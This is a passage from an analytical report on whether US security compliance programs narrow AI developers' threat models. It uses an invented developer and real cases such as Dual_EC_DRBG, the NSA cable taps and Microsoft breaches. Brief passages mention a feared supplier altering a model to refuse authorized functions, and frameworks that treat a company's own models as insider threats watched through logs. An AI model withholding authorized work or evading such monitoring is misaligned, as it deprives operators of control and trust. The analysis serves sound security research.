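The guide also has a worksheet on which an organization lists each attacker, marks whether it is in scope, and rates its capability, intent and targeting on scales from 0 to 100. Halyard could enter the National Security Agency (NSA) as a nation-state and the Navy as a customer. It would rate the NSA's capability close to 100. The agency's intent and targeting would be much harder to judge, and Halyard might reasonably rate them low.

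NIST's definition of a threat is narrower, covering harm that comes "through an information system" by means such as unauthorized access. A secret tap on Halyard's network would fit. A court order to hand over a customer's prompts fits badly, because a court has authorized the access. A Navy threat to cancel its contract unless Halyard changed its terms of use would not fit, because it could hurt the company without involving an information system.

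CMMC Level 2 requires a company to assess its risks periodically, but lets the company choose which attackers to consider. Halyard could therefore meet the requirement whether or not it listed the NSA as an attacker.

The government mostly appears in the control sets as the party to protect. NIST wrote SP 800-171 for agencies to include in contracts with companies. It presented SP 800-172, the source of CMMC's Level 3 requirements, as a defense against "state-sponsored hackers". Those requirements would hinder hackers from any state, though NIST presumably had foreign ones in mind. Even the draft SL5 standard, which addresses attacks by the most capable states, suggests that companies may need the US government's help to screen staff.

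Some rules restrict the government, but they mainly cover what officials may do with information they already have, such as a contractor's trade secrets. The closest to a limit on access is probably SA-9(6), a control in NIST's SP 800-53 catalog. Under the control's text, reproduced in CSF Tools' *SA-9*, an organization keeps "exclusive control" of the keys to encrypted material on someone else's system. An agency would normally use this to protect its data from its cloud provider. But if Halyard stored its weights in a rented cloud and kept the only keys, the cloud company couldn't give anyone a readable copy, even under a court order. CSF Tools shows no baseline that includes the control, so a provider has to choose to adopt it.

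A related control, SA-9(8), by contrast, keeps data in places under US legal jurisdiction. myctrl.tools' *SA-9(8) Processing And Storage Location* presents this as protection for high-impact information. It protects the data from a foreign court, but also makes it easy for an American court to obtain.

Assuming the government is trustworthy is reasonable for the data these programs protect, since the Navy, for example, already owns the manuals Halyard holds and has no need to steal them. The assumption is weaker for things the government doesn't own, such as Halyard's unreleased weights or a foreign company's prompts.

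### Controls against a home-state intruder

The best reply to the structural argument is that most controls work the same way regardless of who is attacking. An encrypted file is as unreadable to the NSA as to a foreign service if neither has the key. A company that builds good defenses against foreign spies therefore gets much of its protection against American ones without extra work.

This is true of many controls, but it mainly applies to covert intrusion. The table compares a break-in with a court order.

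| Control | If a US agency breaks in secretly | If a court orders Halyard to hand over data |
|---|---|---|
| Encrypted links between sites | A tap on the cable yields nothing readable | No effect, because Halyard has the keys |
| Keys that only the customer holds | Stored files stay unreadable | Halyard can supply only unreadable files |
| Limited permissions | One hijacked account or recruited employee can reach less | No effect, because the company itself has to comply |
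| Logs | May reveal the intruder | Help Halyard show what it handed over |
| Background investigations | Little effect, since the agency's own recruit would probably pass | No effect |
| US staff and data centers | Stricter surveillance law applies than abroad | Make the order easier to enforce |
| Government-validated encryption | Helps only if the government approved a sound algorithm | No effect, because Halyard has the keys |
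| Incident reports to the Defense Department | Could tell the intruder's own government what Halyard has found | No effect |

The last two rows depend most on the government's good faith. Background investigations depend on it too, because the government decides who passes.

Customer-held keys are the only control in the table that offers much protection against a court order, and they work better for stored data than for a running model. A hosted model needs readable prompts, so an order could still cover prompts that Halyard can read while the service is running. Deleting logs promptly would reduce what Halyard has to hand over, but its contracts and any duty to preserve evidence limit how much it can delete.

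None of these controls helps against contractual pressure, because a customer can threaten to leave without having access to any system. Halyard's protection comes from its contract terms, its lawyers and its other customers.

### Dual_EC_DRBG and validated encryption

Encryption also depends on keys that an attacker can't predict. Software usually produces them with a random-number generator, which stretches a short secret into a long series of bits. NIST used to recommend four generator designs, including Dual_EC_DRBG.

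Dual_EC_DRBG uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve. A computer can easily multiply such a point by a whole number, but nobody can practically work backward from the result to the number. The generator keeps a secret number, *s*. In each round, it uses the first coordinate, x, of two new points:

output = x(s·Q)

next secret = x(s·P)

Someone who sees only the output can't find *s*. But suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number *e* for which P = e·Q. That person can recover the point behind the output and multiply it by *e*:

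e·(s·Q) = s·(e·Q) = s·P

The first coordinate of this point is the next secret, which reveals every later output and any encryption keys the software makes from those outputs. The real generator drops 16 bits from each output, so the attacker has to try up to 65,536 possibilities, which is easy for a computer. Finding the next secret without *e* is impractical, so the back door works only for someone who has *e*, including anyone who steals it.

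In September 2013, documents leaked by the former NSA contractor Edward Snowden suggested that the NSA had deliberately sabotaged the algorithm, according to Nextgov's *NIST Removes NSA-Tainted Algorithm From Cryptographic Standards* (2014). NIST immediately advised against using it. In April 2014, NIST (2014) dropped it from the draft of its revised recommendations, citing its own evaluation and "the lack of public confidence in the algorithm". NIST issued the final revision in 2015.

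In its 2014 announcement, NIST describes the weakness as a concern that commenters had raised and does not accuse the NSA. Techdirt's *NIST Finally Removes NSA-Compromised Crypto Algorithm From Random Number Generator Recommendations* goes further and repeats reports that the NSA paid the security company RSA $10 million to make the algorithm the default in one of its products. The evidence for a deliberate back door is strong, but the government has not publicly confirmed one.

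The authorization programs require encryption that the government has validated. Validation tests whether a product implements an approved algorithm correctly, so a product that correctly implements a flawed algorithm can pass. NIST's published list of validated products had some that included Dual_EC_DRBG, a flawed algorithm. If CMMC's current scoring had applied then, a contractor that relied on one of those products would have kept all its points for encryption, while a contractor with sounder but unvalidated software would have lost three.

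However, the rules never required anyone to use Dual_EC_DRBG. Three other generators were available, and most products on NIST's list included more than one. Validation also catches ordinary programming mistakes, which are probably far more common than deliberate back doors. Halyard can keep its validated encryption and still ask its suppliers which algorithms they use by default. NIST told agencies to do the same in 2014.

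### The taps between Google's and Yahoo's data centers

In late October 2013, The Washington Post reported that the NSA and its British counterpart, GCHQ, were intruding more directly, by copying data from the private cables that Yahoo and Google each used to link their data centers. The article also ran in The Tico Times as *NSA infiltrates links to Yahoo, Google data centers worldwide, Snowden documents say* (2013). An NSA document from January 2013 reported 181,280,466 new records in the preceding 30 days, ranging from the senders and times of emails to text, audio and video.

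Google guarded its buildings with cameras, biometric checks and round-the-clock staff, but the taps were on the cables outside. An NSA sketch marked the point where the public internet met Google's internal network, with a note that encryption was "added and removed here!" The NSA could apparently read the traffic on Google's side of that point.

The NSA's director, Keith Alexander, who had not yet read the article, denied that the agency had broken into databases or had access to the companies' servers. As Reason pointed out, the article was about the links between data centers, so his denial did not contradict it. Barton Gellman, who reported the story, told PBS that the NSA had data in forms that existed only inside the companies' systems. This is fairly good evidence of a tap, although Gellman did not know where the tap was.

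Under a program called PRISM, the NSA could already lawfully compel both companies to turn over data that matched search terms a court had approved. Collection abroad had looser rules and less oversight. In 2011, a judge had ruled that similar but much smaller collection from cables in the United States was illegal.

Google was already hurrying to encrypt its links when The Post contacted it. Eric Grosse, its vice president for security engineering, called government agencies "among the most skilled players in this game". In March 2014, Google's *Staying at the forefront of email security and reliability* announced that every Gmail message was now encrypted as it moved between data centers. The Next Web's *Yahoo follows Google in protecting user data* (2013) reported that Yahoo promised similar protection that November. In *Status Update*, Stamos announced that Yahoo had finished encrypting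 its data center traffic on March 31, 2014.

In *Protecting customer data from government snooping*, Smith (2013), Microsoft's general counsel, wrote that government snooping "potentially now constitutes an 'advanced persistent threat'", the term NIST uses for the attackers that CMMC's Level 3 requirements are meant to protect against. Microsoft had no direct evidence that any government had reached its customers' data without authorization, but it planned to encrypt traffic between its data centers by the end of 2014. It also promised to tell business and government customers about legal orders for their data and to challenge gag orders in court. It needed these promises because encryption can't protect data from a court order when the company has the keys.

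This episode supports the view that good controls work against any intruder. Encrypting the links blocks a tap by either the NSA or a foreign service. Nobody outside the agencies can say how much the encryption reduced their collection, since the agencies could look for another way in. The encryption did not affect PRISM.

The assessment boundary also matters. FedRAMP requires validated encryption for Halyard's government service, but no assessor would normally check the private link between Halyard's training cluster and its weight store. If Halyard sent its two-terabyte model over that link unencrypted, one tap could capture the whole model.

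### The Defense Department's dispute with Anthropic

In 2026, the Defense Department acted openly against Anthropic, which had asked it to rule out autonomous weapons and mass surveillance of Americans. Metz's *Anthropic Fails for Now to Halt US Label as a Supply-Chain Risk* reports that the government cited national security in rejecting any restrictions.

President Trump and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth responded on February 27 and March 3 by designating Anthropic a supply-chain risk, ordering all federal agencies to permanently stop using its products, and banning defense contractors from doing any business with it, even outside military work. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) gives this account and calls the government's record justifying these actions "slim".

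The department had made two designations under two different laws, as Anthropic (2026) explained in its appeal brief, and courts reached opposite results on them:

- The California court blocked the designation under 10 U.S.C. 3252 in March and ruled against the government again in August. The judge found that Anthropic's products did not pose a meaningful threat to national security and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to Kelley (2026), in *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*.
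- The federal appeals court in Washington, DC, declined to suspend the designation under 41 U.S.C. 4713 in April, in an order that appears in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). On September 25 it upheld that designation by two votes to one.

The September ruling lets the department keep removing Claude from its systems and barring its use for defense work, according to *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026). Anthropic said it was considering further review.

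In this dispute, the department saw the supplier as the possible attacker. The majority held that the department had "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might alter Claude so that it would not perform functions the department considered authorized and necessary. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* quotes Judge Neomi Rao, who was in the majority, calling the technology "a fundamental black box" during the argument in May.

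A cloud authorization can't settle this kind of concern. Claude had already reached FedRAMP High, IL4 and IL5 on Amazon's cloud, but those authorizations covered the security of the service, and Anthropic still controlled how it trained the model. The designations also didn't stop the separate FedRAMP process, which Anthropic's own products were still going through in November.

The dispute also shows that a public threat can be broader than the law behind it. The Justice Department later told the California court that the designation under section 3252 would not stop defense contractors from using Claude for other work. They could even use it under a general license to write software for a national security system, according to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk “Designation”*, a law firm's summary. A contractor that had read only the original ban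 could well have stopped using Claude entirely.

Whichever court was right, Halyard should plan for a government customer that uses its buying power in a dispute. Better security would not have helped Anthropic, but Halyard can negotiate terms on permitted uses and termination before it signs a contract, and avoid depending on one agency for most of its revenue.

In the dispute, the government acted through contracts, designations and public orders. The public accounts don't describe officials breaking into Anthropic's systems or copying its weights, so Halyard can infer little from the dispute about how likely a US agency is to attack covertly.

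There also appears to be no public evidence that US officials have used access from a security assessment against an AI developer. That is only weak reassurance, because a developer might never find out. The public learned about the NSA's taps on Google and Yahoo through a leak. Nextgov reported that the NSA has also looked for ways into the environment where ChatGPT Mil runs. If NSA testers find a flaw, they can help fix it, but they also learn how to get in. Halyard can ask for a written promise that testers will report every flaw they find, but it would have no reliable way to check that they did.

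## Testing whether compliance narrows a developer's view of threats

CMMC, FedRAMP and the impact levels contain little about some attackers who matter to an AI developer, such as the home government or a thief who wants unreleased model weights. But Halyard, the invented AI developer, could meet every requirement in its Navy enclave and still keep a much longer list of attackers for its own use. Whether real companies do this depends on how people behave, so it can't be learned from the requirements alone.

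The complaint that compliance narrows a company's view of threats combines three claims, and each needs its own evidence:

- The control set omits threats. To support this, someone has to find weaknesses that remain in organizations that fully comply.
- Staff stop looking for threats beyond the control set. This needs a comparison, either of the same staff before and after their company took on the requirements, or of similar staff at companies with and without them.
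- Spending on compliance displaces other security work. This needs budgets or time records showing that other work shrank, and some reason to think that the lost work would have done more good.

Any of these can be true without the others. A control set might omit bribery even though the security team is focused on it. Or the team might worry about bribery but have nobody free to deal with it, because everyone is preparing for an assessment.

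### What full compliance leaves exposed

*Compliance Cautions* (Stevens, Dykstra and colleagues, 2020) is the most direct study of what compliance standards omit. It examined three US standards: the tax agency's rules for federal tax information, the payment card industry's rules, and one electric grid standard. The researchers assumed that an organization followed each standard perfectly and literally, and asked what could still go wrong.

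Six researchers with an average of 14 years' experience read the tax rules line by line. Each worked alone and logged every passage that could lead to poor security. The group then kept only the findings that all six accepted. Smaller groups read the other two standards. Four compliance experts reviewed 49 of the findings. They "confirmed" a problem if they had seen it or its consequences in practice, and called it "plausible" if they thought it could happen elsewhere.

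| Standard | Controls | Problems found | Of these, high or extremely high risk | Reviewed by experts | Confirmed | Plausible | Rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Federal tax information | 309 | 81 | 15 | 20 | 17 | 1 | 2 |
| Payment cards | 851 | 46 | 8 | 20 | 18 | 2 | 0 |
| Electric grid | 79 | 21 | 5 | 9 | 1 | 7 | 1 |
| Total | 1,239 | 148 | 28 | 49 | 36 | 10 | 3 |

The experts' confirmation of 36 problems out of 49 is weaker evidence than it seems, because 35 of the 36 come from two of the standards. The expert on the grid standard, who had helped write that family of standards, confirmed only one of nine and said that other documents in the family cover much of the rest. The researchers also favored the riskiest findings when they chose what to send to the experts, so the 73 percent rate can't be applied to all 148. On the other hand, the experts all worked in compliance, which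 gave them some reason to judge the standards leniently.

Some of the problems were omissions. The tax rules, for example, let technicians restore a backup without checking whether an attacker had already tampered with it. In another case the rules did harm by requiring passwords to expire, which encourages people to write the new ones down. An organization might have chosen better without the rules.

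The payment card rules applied only to the part of the network that held card data, a limit Halyard would recognize. A company could pass with no safeguards anywhere else, and an intruder could then take over a neglected server and try to cross into the protected part. The researchers reported this and later heard that the next version of the standard would cover the whole network. The people who write a standard can therefore fix a gap that comes from the assessment boundary, if they choose to.

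Stevens and colleagues did not audit CMMC or FedRAMP, so their numbers don't measure how many problems those programs have. But all four experts had seen auditors use the standards as line-by-line checklists, and CMMC's scoring works in much the same way. For an AI developer, omission is also the easiest of the three claims to establish without a study, as the gaps around commercial model weights show.

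### Whether staff stop looking

The best available evidence goes against the claim that compliance makes staff stop looking for threats. *Above and Beyond* (Stevens, Kokulu and colleagues, 2022) surveyed 40 US security professionals, mostly in government, information technology and education. Thirty-seven said their organizations had added safeguards that they believed compliance didn't require. Half reported hunting for intruders who had already got past their defenses, which CMMC requires only at Level 3, and 16 reported using threat modeling.

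The people doing the compliance work also had little faith in the requirements. Only 10 thought compliance adequately protected their organizations from most threats. Twelve said it fails against sophisticated attacks, and seven said it fails against insiders. These are the attackers that matter most for model weights.

People who care about going beyond compliance are more likely to answer a survey about it, and some respondents may have been wrong about what their rules required. The standard respondents used most often was NIST's Cybersecurity Framework, which is voluntary for most organizations and much less rigid than CMMC. I expect the true share that goes beyond compliance to be lower than 37 in 40, though probably still a majority.

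More worryingly, the survey suggests that some organizations look beyond compliance only after an incident. Without being asked directly, 21 participants said that a past incident had led to new safeguards. One described an organization that "does not embrace complementary measures, which has led to several incidents", and that added defenses only afterward. Learning this way is expensive but workable for many kinds of loss, but it works badly for model weights, which a developer can't recall after a theft.

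Organizations could instead ask their staff to think about attackers before anything happens. Stevens, Votipka and colleagues, in *The Battle for New York*, tried this in 2017 at New York City Cyber Command, which defends the city government's systems. It had relied mainly on commercial security products and on city and industry guidelines. The researchers taught 25 of its 67 employees a method adapted from military planning. Applied to Halyard, the steps would look like this:

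1. State the goal, such as keeping unreleased models secret.
2. Find the asset on which everything else depends. Here it is the weight store.
3. List what that asset has to do and what it needs in order to do it. The weight store needs the identity system to decide who may open a file.
4. Ask how each of those needs could fail. An intruder might create a new administrator account.
5. Ask who could cause the failure and what they would need. It could be a foreign spy with a stolen password, or an employee who already has access.
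6. Write a plan to prevent it, for example by requiring a second person to approve each new administrator.

After an hour of training, participants took about 37 minutes on average to apply the method to their own jobs. They proposed 147 defenses. They said 33 percent were new, 31 percent improved on something the city already had, and 36 percent were already in place. The paper's introduction overstates the result by combining the first two groups and calling 64 percent of the proposals "new and unimplemented".

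Twelve of the 25 participants said the exercise showed them something about their systems they had never considered. Thirty days later, 20 reported using the method in their daily routine. Over 120 days, the defenses the city adopted from these plans blocked 541 intrusion attempts, stopped attackers from hijacking five privileged accounts, and led staff to fix three flaws in public web servers.

The study had no comparison group, so some of these attacks might have failed anyway. That is less likely because the city put the new defenses in "blind spots" that its existing tools didn't cover. The study is good evidence that a few hours of structured thinking can find problems that routine work misses.

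It is much weaker evidence that compliance had caused the blind spots. Before the training, seven participants said they prioritized following compliance frameworks, but 13 were unsure which programs or policies applied to them. Rules probably haven't narrowed people's thinking much if they don't know which ones apply to them. A simpler explanation for the blind spots is that nobody had asked the participants to spend an hour thinking about attackers.

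A compliance program can still give people a reason not to look for security problems. Two sections of the payment card rules required extra checks only for companies that had a particular safeguard, so a manager worried about the checks could avoid them by not having the safeguard. The grid expert in *Compliance Cautions* complained that regulators fine companies even for violations that the companies find and report themselves. A company that looks harder for violations may therefore pay more in fines.

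CMMC has a milder version of this problem. If Halyard runs an extra test on its enclave and finds an unmet requirement, the score it can honestly report can fall, and ignoring the finding could lead to a False Claims Act case. CMMC's allowance for temporary deficiencies eases the problem, but from a purely legal point of view, Halyard is safest looking for unknown problems outside the boundary.

### Whether compliance displaces other work

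The displacement claim is popular but poorly tested. *COMMAND* (2022), a proposal for measurable security mandates, describes checklist certification as mostly paperwork that is likely to "divert resources from actually improving security", which is a reasonable suspicion but not a measured result.

*Compliance Cautions* gives some idea of what compliance costs in staff time:

- One partner organization had assigned 10 percent of its workforce solely to compliance.
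- New York City Cyber Command's compliance team and several technicians spent about four months preparing for one inspection under the tax rules.
- Companies under the payment card rules typically put one or two people on repairs full time for 30 to 40 days before an inspection.
- Grid companies often spend a year preparing for an audit that lasts a week.

Ten percent of Halyard's workforce would be 90 people, twice the size of the whole security team that RAND suggests for SL3. Halyard's compliance work should need far fewer people because its enclave is small.

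But the time spent on compliance doesn't by itself show that other security work was displaced. Some of those four months went into finding and fixing real problems, and nobody recorded what the technicians would have done otherwise. Compliance can also increase the total that a company spends on security. One participant in *Above and Beyond* dismissed it as a way for people to cover themselves and "make leaders invest in security", but a security chief who can't get money any other way might see that investment as a benefit.

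Displacement is most likely where the budget is fixed. Half of the 40 professionals in that survey said budget limits were a key factor in choosing extra safeguards. A small defense manufacturer may well have a fixed budget. A frontier AI developer usually doesn't, but it may still run short of experienced security engineers. If the two people who understand Halyard's identity system spend three months collecting evidence about the enclave, work on the weight store has to wait, however much money the company has.

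### Failures at authorized cloud providers

Break-ins at authorized providers offer another test. A break-in shows that the list of controls was inadequate only if the weakness was inside the assessment boundary and the provider had met every requirement. The weakness could instead have been outside the boundary, or inside it but in violation of a requirement. Auditors certified the retailer Target under the payment card rules in September 2013, and a massive breach followed in November, but that sequence alone doesn't show which kind of weakness was responsible.

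Four well-known cases involve Microsoft, which supplies much of the government's email and cloud computing.

In 2023, hackers linked to China used a stolen Microsoft signing key to read the email of more than 500 people at 22 organizations, including the US commerce secretary. A signing key is used to certify that a user has logged in, so whoever holds it can impersonate almost anyone. Microsoft had created this key in 2016 for consumer accounts, but a flaw in its software meant the key also worked for business and government mailboxes. The Cyber Safety Review Board, a federal panel that investigated major incidents, concluded in 2024 that Microsoft could have prevented the intrusion. The company had stopped replacing such keys by hand in 2021, after an outage, and had no system to alert staff when keys were old.

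The key belonged to a consumer system outside the boundary, but the government's email service, which was inside it, wrongly accepted the key. NIST's catalog already includes a control for managing cryptographic keys, so the main problem was where that control applied. FedRAMP's current scoping test should bring such a key inside the boundary, if someone realizes the key can open government mail. The board could not establish how the hackers got the key.

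Beginning in late 2023, Russian intelligence hackers tried a few common passwords against many accounts and got into an old Microsoft test account. A limit on failed logins does little against this technique, because each account gets only a few attempts. The test account did not require a second proof of identity. The hackers then used a forgotten test application with excessive permissions to reach the email of senior executives and security staff. In April 2024, CISA ordered affected agencies to look for passwords and other secrets in messages they had exchanged with Microsoft.

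The test account was almost certainly outside any government assessment boundary. CMMC and FedRAMP both address stolen and guessed passwords, and the standard remedy would probably have worked, but nobody had applied it to that account. Halyard should worry about this case most, because its training cluster is in the same position.

ProPublica reported in July 2025 that Microsoft was using engineers in China to help maintain Defense Department cloud systems. The engineers had no direct access, so they sent instructions to Americans with security clearances, called "digital escorts", who entered the commands but often lacked the technical skill to tell whether a command was harmful. Microsoft said the arrangement followed the government's rules, and it stopped using China-based engineers for this work within days of the report.

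If Microsoft was right about the rules, this weakness existed inside the boundary even though the requirement was met. The rule controlled who had access, and the person with access was a cleared American. It did not address the possibility that this person would simply do what someone else asked. The reporting described a risk and did not identify an attack that exploited it, but of the four examples, this one still best supports the claim that a control set can omit a threat.

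ProPublica reported in 2026 that FedRAMP reviewers had asked for years how GCC High, a Microsoft cloud for sensitive government work, protected data as it moved between servers, and that Microsoft had not fully explained it. FedRAMP authorized the service anyway in December 2024, when many agencies and contractors already relied on it. Any weakness would have been inside the boundary, but the reviewers didn't have enough evidence to tell whether Microsoft met the requirement.

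Only one of the four cases clearly fits the complaint that the requirements were too narrow, and only if Microsoft read the rules correctly. The others resulted from where the boundary was drawn or from weak verification. Trying to improve the programs by adding controls would have done little about the old test account.

These cases can't show whether authorized services fail more or less often than others, because they all involve one company and are known only because something went wrong. They also offer some support for compliance, since the State Department discovered the 2023 intrusion using detailed logs that it had paid extra for and many other customers didn't have.

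### What AI developers say about their attackers

Frontier AI developers publish safety frameworks that describe how they will handle severe risks from their models. Some frameworks list the attackers that the company's security should stop. If compliance narrows a developer's thinking, that list might get shorter or start to resemble the government's requirements after the company obtains an authorization.

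Anthropic has published the most detail. It uses AI Safety Levels (ASLs), packages of safeguards that get stricter as models become more dangerous. Section 4.2 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025), which took effect that May, lists which attackers are in and out of scope for ASL-3. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July 8, replaces such lists with recommendations for the whole industry. The strictest recommendations apply to AI that could automate or dramatically speed up AI research.

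| Attacker | May 2025, ASL-3 | July 2026, strictest recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| Criminals, terrorists and corporate spies | In scope | In scope |
| States using broad, untargeted methods | In scope | In scope |
| States that target the company | Out of scope | In scope, unless a credible safety regime binds them |
| Employees with no access to systems that process weights | In scope | In scope |
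| Employees who have or can request that access | Out of scope | In scope, up to the chief executive |
| The company's own models | Handled separately from the security standard | In scope |

The two columns describe protections for models with different capabilities, so the table exaggerates how much Anthropic's view changed. The 2025 policy already included plans for a higher level, ASL-4, that would protect more capable models from theft by states. Still, the later document is more explicit about insiders and about the models themselves. It doesn't support the idea that Anthropic's list of attackers shrank over a year in which Claude was available through authorized clouds.

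In 2025, Anthropic excluded "sophisticated" insiders, which it defined as those who had standing access to systems that process weights or could request temporary access. The exclusion covered even an ordinary engineer with the right permissions, because the definition depended on access rather than on skill or ties to a spy agency. RAND's SL3, by contrast, is meant to stop some employees with sensitive access.

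The 2026 document is also weaker in one respect. A wider list of attackers is less useful if the company doesn't promise to stop them, and Anthropic says it can't commit to the industry-wide recommendations on its own. Its own commitments include ambitious research on security against the best-resourced attackers, and central logs of all critical AI development, which AI would search for suspicious behavior by employees and models.

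Neither version of Anthropic's policy uses a government authorization as proof of security. The 2025 policy lists NIST's SP 800-53 among several frameworks to align with "where appropriate", next to RAND's study and SOC 2, a common commercial audit. It also calls for threat modeling with tools such as MITRE's ATT&CK catalog. The 2026 policy doesn't cite FedRAMP, CMMC or NIST. In it, Anthropic says it found specific lists of controls for future models "overly rigid" and prefers to ask what argument a developer should make and which attackers that argument should address. This suggests that compliance has not narrowed Anthropic's view of threats to a checklist.

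OpenAI is harder to compare because it says less about attackers. Its main document on severe risks is the *Preparedness Framework* (2025). In that version, a model's capabilities trigger stronger security controls, much as at Anthropic, and a sale to the government does not. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* explains the capability trigger for models with "High" biological or chemical capabilities.

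OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* came out on May 28, 2026, a month after the company announced its FedRAMP 20x Moderate authorization. It describes a security program that protects model weights, training data and customer data. The description groups the dangers into network, device and personnel risks but doesn't say which attackers the program should stop. It cites ISO 27001, related international standards and SOC 2 audits as evidence, but not FedRAMP, although the new authorization would have been easy to mention.

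An ordinary explanation for this is that OpenAI (2026) presented the document as an account of how it meets new laws in California and the European Union, under which an American government certification matters less. The document does draw on NIST's AI Risk Management Framework, but that is voluntary guidance and not one of the control sets used for authorization.

OpenAI lists encryption, continuous monitoring, detailed logs and approval by more than one person as protections for unreleased model weights. The approval rule goes beyond NIST's baselines and protects an asset that FedRAMP doesn't cover.

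The test works less well for Google DeepMind and xAI. Google DeepMind's 2025 framework states its security recommendations in terms of RAND's levels, which are defined by the attackers they should stop. Google's cloud already had FedRAMP authorization when Google DeepMind published its first framework in 2024, so there is no framework from before authorization to compare it with. xAI's August 2025 framework aimed to stop motivated non-state attackers, which leaves out foreign intelligence services. It came a year before Grok for Government launched on GenAI.mil, so it can serve only as a baseline for later comparison.

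All of this concerns what companies publish. A developer may keep its real threat model secret because a list of the attackers it doesn't plan to stop would help them. It may also publish a longer list of threats than its staff use.

### The case that authorization improves security

The opposing view is that developers under pressure to release models would neglect security if customers didn't insist on it. On this view, companies won't act on a threat model unless customers require it, and authorization forces them to separate systems, keep logs and let outsiders test their defenses.

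The Inspector General's 2019 findings on defense contractors suggest a good case for stricter mandates. One participant in *Above and Beyond* said that "very often even the baseline controls are not even implemented well". In the same survey, 32 of the 40 professionals listed multi-factor login as an addition to what compliance required of them. CMMC Level 2 requires it, so a stricter mandate would have made some organizations adopt a safeguard that was otherwise voluntary.

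Expert advice without a mandate also spreads unevenly. *Measuring NIST Authentication Standards Compliance by Higher Education Institutions* (Apthorpe, Beavers and colleagues, 2024) compared the login policies of 135 US and Canadian colleges with NIST's guidance. Multi-factor login was widespread but not universal, and many colleges still used password expiration and other outdated practices. This supports the case for stronger incentives, but the study didn't measure whether colleges with better policies had fewer break-ins. Mandates also spread whatever their writers believed at the time, including outdated advice such as the tax rules' requirement that passwords expire.

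Evidence on actual harm is thinner. The British government reports that organizations with Cyber Essentials, its certificate for a few basic safeguards, make 92 percent fewer insurance claims. But careful companies are more likely to seek a certificate, so the certificate can't account for the whole difference. The scheme also targets common attacks from the internet, which are much easier to stop than attacks by a foreign intelligence service.

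Kwon and Johnson's 2014 study of US healthcare organizations partly supports both sides. They found that organizations that invested in security before a failure had fewer failures later, but that the benefit was smaller when outside pressure had driven the investment. Required security can therefore help, though less than security that a company chooses because it understands the danger.

The clearest effect of authorization on AI developers is that they run government services in separate environments. OpenAI probably would not have put ChatGPT Mil in its own environment if the Defense Department hadn't required it. This separation mainly protects the government's data and the copy of the model that serves the government.

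The argument is weaker for the rest of the company. In October 2024, six months before Claude reached FedRAMP High on Google's cloud, Anthropic published a security plan that included:

- separate levels of clearance for employees, with limits on who may see training techniques
- approval by more than one person for access to weights
- central storage and analysis of security logs
- outside testers who would imitate malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers
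- fake model weights, placed as traps for intruders

The plan, which Anthropic (2026) keeps on its page of policy updates, was explicitly non-binding. It cited the models' growing danger as the reason for these measures, several of which go beyond the government's usual requirements. OpenAI also seems to have had motives other than compliance. In August 2026, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (OpenAI, 2026) described how the company had isolated and tested its research environments more thoroughly after a security incident, and it did not mention an authorization.

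The claim that these measures would not exist without authorization therefore looks false for at least two leading developers. Authorization still makes it harder for a company to announce a plan and not follow through, because an outside assessor asks to see the logs, at least for systems inside the authorization boundary. Smaller developers without a public safety framework may also need this outside pressure more than Anthropic or OpenAI do.

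### What timing can show

Anthropic announced Claude's authorization on Google's cloud in April 2025 and on Amazon's in June. Between those announcements, on May 14, it widened the group of insiders that ASL-3 excluded. Someone could easily mistake this timing for proof that authorization narrows a company's view of threats.

But Anthropic also applied the ASL-3 protections for the first time that May, when it released Claude Opus 4. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had prepared them because it expected coming models to be more dangerous. A standard that excludes more insiders is easier to meet, so the release explains the change at least as well as the authorizations do.

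Anthropic gave its reason in the policy's record of changes. The biological and chemical danger it had in mind at this level came from large numbers of people using a model without safeguards, which it thought more likely to happen through tricks that defeat the safeguards than through theft. It judged that employees added little to the risk because few of them could steal a model. This is open to doubt, since a single thief could give a stolen model to many people, but the argument is about the model and is unrelated to federal data.

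The authorizations covered services that Google and Amazon ran, and the assessments mostly took place at those companies. The authorizations therefore also seem unlikely to have changed how Anthropic's security team thought about its own engineers.

Three other problems affect any such comparison. A developer may change its security in preparation for an authorization, so the "before" version already contains some of the effect. Companies with strong security are more likely to apply, which can make authorization look better than it is. More capable models attract both government customers and spies, so a developer may tighten its security and obtain an authorization in the same year without either causing the other.

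Timing can sometimes rule out a cause. A 2026 authorization can't be the reason Halyard built a logging system in 2024, unless Halyard was preparing for the authorization. A sudden change to a system right after an assessor's finding about it is decent evidence that the assessor caused the change. The published frameworks don't contain evidence that specific.

A better test would track one company over time, both inside and outside the assessed boundary. Halyard could record how quickly its engineers patch the training cluster before and after each assessment of the enclave. If patching slows before assessments and recovers afterward, compliance is probably displacing other work. If the cluster gets better login controls and logging soon after the enclave does, the benefits of compliance are spreading. Halyard could also keep each year's internal list of attackers and check whether it gets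 shorter.

The July 2026 suspension lets researchers do something similar across many companies, because it removed the deadline for contractors preparing for outside assessments for reasons unrelated to any one company's security. Researchers could compare contractors that had already passed an assessment with similar ones that were still preparing, and look at how the second group used the extra time. If their security staff turned to neglected systems and new threats, that would be some evidence for the displacement claim, which now has none. If the companies cut their security budgets instead, that would mean compliance had led them to fund security work they would not otherwise have done.
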